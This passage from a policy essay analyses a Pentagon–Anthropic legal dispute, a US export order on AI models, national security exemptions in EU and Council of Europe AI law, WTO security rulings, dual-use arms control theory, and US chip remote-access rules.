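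The wording of the 2018 Act probably helped the Pentagon, because it covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. If "manipulate" is read broadly, the Act might apply to a developer that trains its model to refuse certain orders, even without hostile intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant. A broad reading would also cover many suppliers, because nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse something.

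On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that the full court is less deferential than this panel.

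Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for them. The California ruling went against the wider bans, which covered other federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business. This division is fairly sensible policy, although no court designed it.

Just Security contrasts two earlier Supreme Court decisions, but neither decision settles what a judge should do when the government uses national security as a pretext. The justices largely deferred to the president on national security when they reviewed Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. They rejected the official explanation for a citizenship question in the census as a pretext. In Just Security's view, courts would have good reason to defer if the Pentagon had simply judged Claude unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not if it used the designation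 to punish advocacy.

### If only safety, or only control, had been at stake

If the government had cared only about safety, it would have had little reason to fight over the two bans. When a manufacturer warns that its product is not reliable enough for a certain job, the usual response is to ask for the test results. Amodei's email of 15 January had explained how the models behave and where they fail. The Pentagon could have run its own tests on Claude, then either declined to use it for killing or shown that Anthropic was too cautious.

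The fear of hidden functions was also a safety concern, and it too would have led to a different response. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before they use it. If they thought those tests inadequate, they had the same reason to worry about every other company's models. The government's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with real alarm. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency began to deploy it. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because even a buyer who distrusts a product may need time to replace it.

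If the government had cared only about control over weapons, it would have refused the contract and bought from one of the many other suppliers Hegseth mentioned. It might also have told contractors not to use Claude in military systems, so that Anthropic's terms didn't affect the Pentagon indirectly, which is close to what the designation under the 2018 Act does. But wanting control over weapons is no reason to stop civil servants at the Treasury from using a chatbot.

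The remaining measures look like punishment, as Judge Lin concluded. They could also have been meant to deter other AI companies from asking for limits of their own, which would increase the Pentagon's control over the whole industry. The First Amendment may forbid the measures in either case, but anger at Anthropic would pass, while a government that wants obedient suppliers would probably act the same way again.

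Rivalry with other states played a surprisingly small part here. Officials talked about winning wars and protecting troops, but they did not base the designation on what China or Russia would gain from the two bans. The direct dispute was over the government's authority over an American company. That authority affects national power only if the bans, or the uncertainty around them, would have made the armed forces less effective. The Pentagon is reportedly not interested in either banned use, so a large effect is unlikely, at least for now.

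### A licence for every foreign user

The June dispute concerned a more familiar kind of safety problem. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch some of what gets through. After someone reported a weakness in these safeguards in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department responded on 12 June with its licence requirement. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, whether at a Chinese military laboratory or a Canadian hospital.

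The department's power to license exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed to protect national security and foreign policy interests. An export normally crosses a border, but the department's regulations also count releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A restriction on foreign persons works in a similar way. A French engineer in California on a temporary visa would need a licence to use the model, but an American colleague in the same office would not.

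Applying export law to a chatbot stretches the law somewhat. It typically applies when a company hands over a machine, a blueprint or software. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Most answers contain no dangerous technical knowledge, but some could, which is presumably why a weakness in the safeguards mattered.

An export order is also harder to challenge in court than a procurement decision. Anthropic won part of its California case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the export law from that kind of review. A company could still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but not merely as unreasonable.

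Caution probably explains Anthropic's decision to cut off Americans too better than protest does. An internet company usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, but not their citizenship. A single business account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Checking them all would take weeks, and every mistake might violate export law. Switching the models off was the quickest way to be sure that no foreigner had access.

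A government that cared only about safety would instead have ordered Anthropic to repair the weak safeguard or suspend the models for all users until it did, because an American can exploit the weakness as easily as a foreigner can. Officials could reply that foreigners are harder to investigate and prosecute, and that foreign intelligence services are among the most dangerous users. Nationality is therefore some guide to risk, but a very rough one, since a restriction on foreigners misses domestic terrorists and covers most of the world's population.

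A government that cared only about power would also have acted differently. It would have wanted to restrict rivals' access from the day the models came out, whether or not the safeguards worked. It might have feared distillation, for example, in which rivals train their own models on a model's answers, even answers to harmless questions. It would probably have exempted allies, and it would have tried to keep the models running for Americans, since taking a useful tool away from its own companies gives it no advantage over a rival.

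The order's timing therefore suggests a concern with safety, while its wording suggests a concern with national power. Its practical effect was closest to a product recall, because everyone lost access. The order is consistent with two explanations. Officials may have expected this result and used the export law as a quick way to get a recall, or they may have wanted to keep the models available to Americans and not foreseen that Anthropic couldn't easily tell American users from foreign ones.

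The effect on the balance of power was probably small in the short run. Shutting down a product doesn't stop a developer's research, so it need not reduce a technical lead. The longer-term effect may be larger. Foreign companies and governments that relied on the two models learned that an American official could cut them off overnight over a fault unrelated to their own conduct. That gives Washington leverage over them, but also a reason for them to buy or build alternatives.

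### Which kind of separation failed?

The two disputes give different answers for each of the four claims about separating AI ethics from national power.

| Claim | The contract dispute | The export order |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual:** people can state the issue without mentioning power | Holds for Claude's reliability, though not for the question of who decides | Holds for the weakness, but not for a remedy that depends on nationality |
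| **Causal:** the outcome would be the same if no power were at stake | Fails, because control over suppliers shaped the outcome | Partly fails, because a safety problem prompted the order but did not determine its form |
| **Legal:** different rules can handle ethics and security | Unsettled while the rehearing petition is pending | Fails, because an export law did the work of a safety rule |
| **Diplomatic:** states can settle the issue without settling questions of power | Untested, because no other state took part | Untested, because the United States acted alone |

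The contract dispute is the clearer example of power shaping an ethical dispute, but the power involved was mostly domestic. It therefore gives less support than the headlines suggested to a sceptic who argues that international rivalry drives disputes over AI ethics. The export order is better evidence for the sceptic because it distinguished between American and foreign users. But the government was also responding to a real safety problem, and a purely self-interested state might have found a better way to keep its advantage.

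The legal failures had different causes. In the contract dispute, the Pentagon used the rules Congress had provided for excluding a saboteur, when the separate rules for choosing a supplier might have been enough. Judges can correct that kind of mistake if they are willing to examine claims of "national security". With the export order, the problem was the law itself. An official who uses an export law to deal with a dangerous model has to describe the danger in terms of foreigners, even if it has little to do with them.

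Congress could have made both disputes easier to settle. If it had passed limits on autonomous weapons and on the surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had less reason to put them in a contract, because they would have applied even under a contract that allowed "any lawful use". If it had given an agency clear authority to suspend an unsafe model for all users, nobody would have needed to ask about citizenship. Neither law would have removed the struggle for power, because legislators would have had to weigh the same military arguments, but they could have weighed them publicly and in advance rather than three days before a deadline.

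## Can law keep civil AI rules and national security apart?

Legislators usually try to keep civil AI rules apart from national security with an exemption, a clause that puts military or security activity outside a law or treaty. They can instead apply the law to that activity but let governments depart from its rules for security reasons. The choice affects what a government has to show when someone objects. Suppose an intelligence service scans the faces of people at a demonstration. If the law exempts national security, the service only has to show that the scan was a security matter. If the law only allows departures, the service also has to justify the scan, perhaps by convincing a judge that no less intrusive method would have worked.

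The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both contain exemptions for national security. European judges and a trade panel have asked governments to justify their use of similar exemptions under older laws.

### The AI Act's exemption

The European Commission's original proposal exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European civil liberties group ECNL. The final exemption is wider. Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to systems insofar as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is a soldier, a ministry or a private contractor.

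The word "exclusively" looks strict, but systems change hands. Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, deals with this. (Recitals guide judges but are not binding rules themselves.) The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* covers three situations:

- If someone uses a military system for a civil purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies and the user must make sure the system complies.
- If a company sells a system for both military and civil purposes, the Act applies and the company must make sure it complies. An army can still use it for defence without following the Act.
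- If an army or intelligence service uses a civil system for security, the Act does not apply to that use.

The exemption therefore depends on the purpose, not the institution, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm. A private company that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency is exempt, but a police force that uses the same software against crime is not. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, are not exempt either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

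### One model, three owners

If a European company builds an AI model that matches faces in drone footage against a list of enemy fighters, and sells it only to the army, the Act does not apply. The company therefore does not have to test the model or give documents to a regulator under the Act.

A few years later the police want the model. If the company sells it to them, the company must make it comply with the Act, but if the army hands it over, the police must do so. The police would probably also become the model's "provider", the Act's term for whoever is responsible for a system's design, because changing the model's purpose would have made it a high-risk system. A provider must show, among other things, that the training data suit the task. That could be difficult for a model trained on battlefield data, and Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering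 Civilian Life* points out that military training data may be classified. The Act normally requires the original developer to share documentation, but not if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The limits on police use of the model depend mostly on whether the video is live or recorded. The Act bans searching live video of public places for law enforcement, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the search, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. They may search recorded video for a particular suspect, but may not run untargeted searches of everyone's faces.

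Finally, the company sells the model to a supermarket chain, which wants to recognise known shoplifters at the door.

| User and purpose | Does the Act apply? | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, to identify fighters | No | None | None |
| Police, to search a street live | Yes | A ban with three exceptions | February 2025 |
| Police, to find a suspect in recordings | Yes | Approval, which the police must request beforehand or within 48 hours, with an exception for some first identifications | December 2027 |
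| Supermarket, to spot shoplifters | Yes | High-risk duties, such as testing by the seller and trained human oversight by the shop | December 2027 |
| Supermarket, to count tins on shelves | Yes | No high-risk duties | None |

The AI Act's ban on live face searches covers only law enforcement. The police generally can't run these searches in the street, but the Act lets a supermarket run them at its entrance. EU data protection law would often stop the supermarket anyway, because it restricts the use of faces to identify people.

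The 2026 postponement set these later start dates. As a side effect, the high-risk duties may never apply to the supermarket's system if the company delivers it before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design afterwards. The police's system must comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same, because it is intended for a public authority.

Now suppose an intelligence service asks the supermarket's security contractor to use the same cameras to look for a foreign spy. The Act doesn't cover that search, even if the contractor looks for shoplifters a minute later. The Act can therefore separate the two purposes in principle, but someone has to record truthfully which purpose each search served. Regulators have little experience with such cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's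 bans a year after they took effect.

### The Council of Europe's broader clause

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It treats defence and national security separately. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the treaty entirely. The European Commission (2025) explains that this exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's founding Statute.

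Under Article 3(2), a state is "not required" to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This wording is looser than the AI Act's, since an activity can relate to national security and also serve other purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers any type of entity. In the supermarket example, a government could probably rely on it even if the spy search also helped the police catch thieves.

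The clause requires exempt activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. States already had those obligations, but the condition makes it harder for a government to argue that the Convention freed it from them. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member of the Council of Europe, has no general exemption for national security, so someone could still bring a case over unlawful surveillance by an intelligence service to the human rights court in Strasbourg.

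### Who decides what counts as national security?

Governments usually decide first where civil rules end and national security begins, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that their decision need not be final. In *Privacy International*, a campaign group challenged British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of phone and internet records from telecommunications companies. The British government argued that EU law did not cover the agencies' activities, and that the safeguards the group wanted would undermine the agencies' work (EU Law Analysis, 2020).

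On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument that national security measures fall outside EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a judgment issued the same day on French and Belgian surveillance laws, it likewise held that "the mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not make EU law inapplicable. Its reasoning depended on who carries out the surveillance. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) explain that EU law covers telecommunications companies even when they act for national security purposes, but not intelligence services that act alone. EU law therefore applies when a service orders a phone company to hand over records, but not when it taps a cable itself.

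The rulings still allowed governments to protect national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court accepted that a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's communications records, provided that the order was temporary and open to review by a court or independent body, to which the state would have to justify it.

The court also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise the country. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the court has refused to extend the term to road safety or the administration of justice. But the definition overlaps with ordinary policing. If the police use AI to search a station for a suspected bomber, the AI Act treats this as law enforcement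 and requires approval. An intelligence service running the same search can say that it is protecting national security, and the Act does not apply.

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's exemption contradicts the 2020 judgments because it covers private companies as well as governments. Since the judgments interpret the EU's founding treaties, she thinks they may override the Act. This is uncertain, because the court was interpreting a privacy law that already regulated telecommunications companies. Its refusal to let governments avoid that law does not clearly oblige the EU to write every later law as broadly. Her practical point, that EU data protection law still applies when a private company collected the personal data, is stronger. An intelligence service that demands the supermarket's video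 may therefore avoid the AI Act, but the supermarket would still be subject to privacy law.

### Russia's trains and the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has faced the same question about trade. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), its main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Countries can therefore restrict weapons and chips more easily than shoes, but an emergency can justify restrictions on any product.

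A WTO panel first interpreted the clause in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the ruling. After relations between Russia and Ukraine deteriorated in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Trucks and trains had to enter from Belarus with special seals, and some goods could not cross at all. Ukraine complained that this violated the freedom of transit.

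Russia argued, without defending the restrictions on their merits, that Article XXI was entirely "self-judging", so the panel had no power to go further once a country invoked it. Ukraine replied that if countries had total discretion, the treaty would not need to list the kinds of situation that qualify. The EU argued on grammatical grounds that the words "which it considers" apply to "necessary" but not to the existence of an emergency, so a panel could check whether one existed.

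The panel agreed that it could review the case, and divided the questions between itself and Russia.

| Question | Who decides? | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel, from the facts | Yes, since 2014 |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | Russia, in good faith | Its explanation was brief but sufficient |
| Could the restrictions plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, by a lenient test | Yes |
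| Were the restrictions necessary? | Russia | The panel did not review this |

Russia won. Mayer Brown (2019), an international law firm, describes the third test as one of "plausibility", which is much easier to pass than a test of necessity. A country close to armed conflict also has to explain less than one whose emergency is less obvious. Political or economic rivalry alone does not count as an emergency.

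Panels can reject a pretext even under a lenient test. In 2020 another panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. It accepted that cutting relations could justify preventing a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not failing to prosecute a service that pirated the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had nothing to do with cutting contact with Qatar.

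The United States has never accepted this kind of review. Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine* reports that the 2019 panel rejected both Russian and American arguments about its jurisdiction. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and against a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, because they found no sufficiently grave emergency. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's national security decisions, and said it would not lift the tariffs in response to the rulings. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A ruling under appeal is not binding, so the measures stayed in place.

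The same position could decide disputes over AI hardware. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States again answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Article XXI covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", and a panel that did hear the case would find it hard to decide whether the chips qualify. A chip sold to a Chinese cloud company might eventually run military software, or it might only run a video recommendation system.

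*Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "trade policy is national security policy". The panel in the Russian case described the two as more separate than that, because WTO members had generally kept military conflicts out of trade disputes by rarely invoking the security exception in Article XXI. For decades, then, the separation depended more on governments' restraint than on the article's wording.

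### The case for exemptions

Without national security exemptions, some AI laws and treaties would probably not exist. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so 27 governments might never have agreed to let the EU regulate their intelligence services. With the exemption, they could agree on rules for hiring software and medical devices. The United States and Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which does not cover defence, on the day it opened, although in Geneva both later opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. This fits the argument but does not prove that they would have refused a convention that covered defence.

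Secrecy is another reason to exclude national security from the AI Act. The Act makes many public bodies register their high-risk systems and report serious incidents. An intelligence service that did this might reveal whom it can recognise and when its software fails, and its targets could adapt. Recital 24 adds that public international law is a more suitable framework than product law for regulating AI used in lethal force. Officials who certify lifts and toys may not be suited to assessing weapons.

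The need for secrecy is a better argument for confidential supervision than for no supervision. The AI Act already makes this compromise for the police. Judges or independent authorities approve live searches, and regulators receive reports on them, which can leave out sensitive operational data. A security-cleared judge could do similar work for an intelligence service. ECNL (2023) points out that human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let states restrict certain rights for national security only if a law permits the restriction and it is necessary and proportionate. States accepted those treaties even though they contain no blanket exemption for national security.

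### The case against

The main objection to the exemptions is that they remove the most dangerous uses from the rules. The AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage the risk of mistakes, but it places no such duty on a company that sells software only for selecting bombing targets, where mistakes can kill people. Other laws apply to bombing, but they do not require the same tests or documents before the software is sold.

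Exemptions also give governments a reason to relabel ordinary activities as national security. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that assesses whether someone entering the EU poses "a security risk". A border agency using it must follow the high-risk rules, but a government might try to avoid them by declaring the screening a matter of national security. SecurityWeek warns in its commentary on the Council of Europe's convention that a country can define almost anything as national security in times of high tension. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, commercial spyware that several EU governments bought, as a precedent for using national security to avoid European oversight.

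She doubts, however, that companies will build many AI systems solely to escape the Act. Its requirements are fairly basic, and the market for security-only products is small, so relabelling a product would lose a company customers. A company can sell one compliant version to everyone. The supermarket, the police and the intelligence service would then all get a tested system, which protects the public from careless design. This does much less to prevent careless or abusive use, because an intelligence service can buy the compliant version and then use it without following the Act. A government can easily relabel a search as a national security matter.

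### What the state still has to be trusted on

Law separates civil AI rules from national security most reliably when a product is put on sale. A regulator can see whether a company offers its software to shops as well as to the army, and can require tests before anyone uses it. Courts can check some public facts afterwards, such as whether there was a war or a private company handed over the data. These checks are usually enough for hiring software, which has little to do with defence.

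Outside review is not enough for secret surveillance. People may never learn that an intelligence service has scanned their faces, and they cannot challenge a search they don't know about. Even if a case reaches a judge, the government controls most of the evidence about the threat. Judges can also disagree about how closely to examine a claim of national security, as American judges did when they issued opposite rulings on Anthropic on much the same facts. The WTO's experience shows that a powerful state can also reject outside review altogether.

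Better drafting could make the law depend less on trust. A law could require a minister to name the threat in writing, set an end date, and let an independent body with access to secret files inspect a sample of searches. The Court of Justice required limits of this kind for bulk data retention in 2020, so they are compatible with protecting a country. But the inspectors would see only the searches that the service had recorded, and they would rely on the service for much of what they knew about the threat.

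## Can military and civilian uses of AI be told apart?

Outsiders usually can't tell military from civilian uses of AI, because the same models and chips serve both. Enforcing a law or treaty that treats the two differently therefore requires inspections inside laboratories or data centres, and inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the rule. Governments have had the same problem with other technologies, and it has prevented some arms agreements but not others.

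### Detection and exposure

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why rival states have limited missiles but not cyberweapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Warships are easy to recognise because they have heavy guns and armour. A dangerous microbe is harder to classify because it may look the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. Observers also get clues from how a country develops a technology and where it deploys it. Slow conversion helps too, because a factory that needs a year to switch from civilian to military products gives other countries a year to notice. The harder it is to tell the two uses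 apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. The higher it is, the more inspectors can learn beyond whether a country is complying. Suppose two rivals ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They might learn how the company builds its power systems, how many drones the country could produce in a war, and which building to bomb to stop production. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns a lot about the country's nuclear programme but very little about its tanks.

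| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | **Best prospects.** States need little extra monitoring, and it would expose little. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | **Modest prospects.** States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | **Modest prospects.** Inspections would expose a lot, but states can limit them or do without. Examples: warships, aircraft | **"Dead zone".** States need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them. Examples: anti-satellite weapons, cyberweapons |

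Vaynman and Volpe predict that few or no agreements in the dead zone will be worth the risk of espionage, even when both sides would like to limit the weapon. Their predictions isolate the effect of technology by holding other influences constant, such as the balance of power and domestic politics.

### Missiles, satellites and shipyards

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Several changed places in the table over time, so the study has 29 cases.

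Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart during the 1960s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Because the Soviets launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the end of the decade the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits in the 1970s.

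Satellites moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could identify their purposes fairly well, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. During the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned towards space stations and other craft that could rendezvous in orbit in many ways. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Armies and shipping companies also depended on satellites by then. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough to create "an unacceptable risk".

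Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and countries keep it separate from their other forces. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry but mentioned no wider military risk. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections.

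Ships have many uses, but outsiders can recognise a battleship while it is still in the shipyard. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited the great powers' fleets without inspections. When states need inspectors for a widely used technology, they often limit where the inspectors can go or how long inspections can continue. A 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period.

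Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Some of these scores look generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary table records no attempt to negotiate limits on them, and the lack of an agreement is evidence only if somebody wanted one. The comparison of missiles with satellites is more convincing. In June 1979 the superpowers signed an agreement on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling. The rivals and the political climate were the same, so the technology is a likely reason for the difference.

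The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe treat its main flaw, the lack of a verification system, as support for their prediction. The convention also shows that states sometimes ban a weapon without being able to check who has it.

### Where does AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think any signs of military use will be hidden in a system's code, which states will refuse to show because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. But "AI" covers several things, some of which are much easier to observe than others. The placements below extend Vaynman and Volpe's theory, particularly for chips, because their data leave out components such as microprocessors.

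| | Can outsiders recognise military use? | What could an inspector expose? | Place in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | No | The whole model | Dead zone |
| **Advanced chips** | No, but they can count the chips | The owner's other work | Dead zone for rules about use, better for rules about quantity |
| **Large data centres** | They can find the building but not see the work | Many customers' secrets | Dead zone, unless the site does one job |
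| **Autonomous drones** | Often for large armed ones, rarely for small ones | Other drones and wartime production | Mostly dead zone |
| **Targeting software** | Only if they get hold of it | What an army can and can't recognise | Dead zone in practice |

Military and civilian uses are hardest to tell apart for model weights, because a general-purpose model can switch from civilian to military work without modification. The user only has to make a different request. Inspecting weights is also riskier than inspecting ships, because anyone with full access to the weights can copy the model.

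The owner of an advanced chip can switch from civilian to military work by loading different software. Telling an advanced chip from an ordinary one is much easier than telling military use from civilian use, because the chips differ in speed and few companies can make the fastest. A government can therefore limit how many advanced chips a country receives without establishing what they are for. Such a limit also restricts civilian users, whereas the naval treaties did not restrict cargo ships.

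An American official said in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities from outside, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of large data centres. Inspecting a commercial data centre could also expose unrelated secrets, since it may serve banks, hospitals and an army at once. A site that only trained frontier models would have fewer such secrets to expose, so it would be closer to a nuclear facility in this respect.

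Vaynman and Volpe class military drones before 2006 as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, but place later ones in the dead zone because cheap commercial drones had spread. Autonomy adds a problem that their table doesn't cover. If an army can use the same drone with or without a human approving each strike, as seems possible with Anduril's Altius, its enemy can't tell from the attack whether a human approved it. Both uses are military, so even knowing exactly which drones are military wouldn't be enough to enforce a rule on human control.

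The military purpose of targeting software can be obvious once someone sees how its developers made it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a plainly military dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. But a dataset has no distinctive physical form and needs no special factory, so outsiders may never come across it. A military that opened its targeting software to inspectors would also show them which ships the software could recognise, and so how to hide others from it.

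For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use them instead of whether others possess them. A state can often see that a hospital has been bombed even if it has never seen the software that chose the target, but it can respond only after the damage is done.

### Why the United States regulates chips

A government that can't observe what a foreign model is for can still restrict the hardware the model needs. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Gupta and Reddie explain that export controls appeal to officials because they can measure a chip's speed, license its shipment and audit the building where it ends up.

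Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet from data centres in other countries. In 2009 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, concluded that selling computing capacity this way fell outside export law, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, sold such access to Chinese customers.

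Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

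"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, added up over all the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an earlier rule, from January 2026, lets officials consider sales to China of chips that score below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Roughly 570 chips just under that limit would reach the November threshold. Data centres linked to share work count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule simply by spreading a customer's chips over many buildings.

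The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the reasons for its rule. But whether the rule applies depends mostly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. If a Chinese drug company wanted remote access to 600 advanced chips to search for cancer treatments, its provider would need a licence, just as it would for an arms manufacturer. The bureau reviews applications case by case and could approve the drug company's. That review is the only stage that distinguishes medicine from weapons, and it depends largely on what the applicant tells officials.

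The rule's one general exception for a civilian use covers commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because the bureau doesn't think they pose the same threat. The exception spares some harmless businesses, but it brings back the problem that chip controls were supposed to avoid, because a customer could run a recommender system one day and train a different kind of model on the same chips the next. Data centres must investigate their customers, but a provider that respects its customers' privacy may not know what they are running.

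The November rule also repealed a control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created it for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, but the government never enforced it. Weights pose a more direct danger than chips, but they are also much easier to move across a border unnoticed.

### Does danger grow with computing power?

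Gupta and Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, think American policy is based on a mistaken assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power its developers used, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse. They call this mistake the "LLM mirage" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as Claude).

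Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on small Nvidia computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A cheap drone with such a model can destroy equipment worth far more than the drone, and limits on large data centres don't affect it. They also point out that Chinese companies trained leading language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls.

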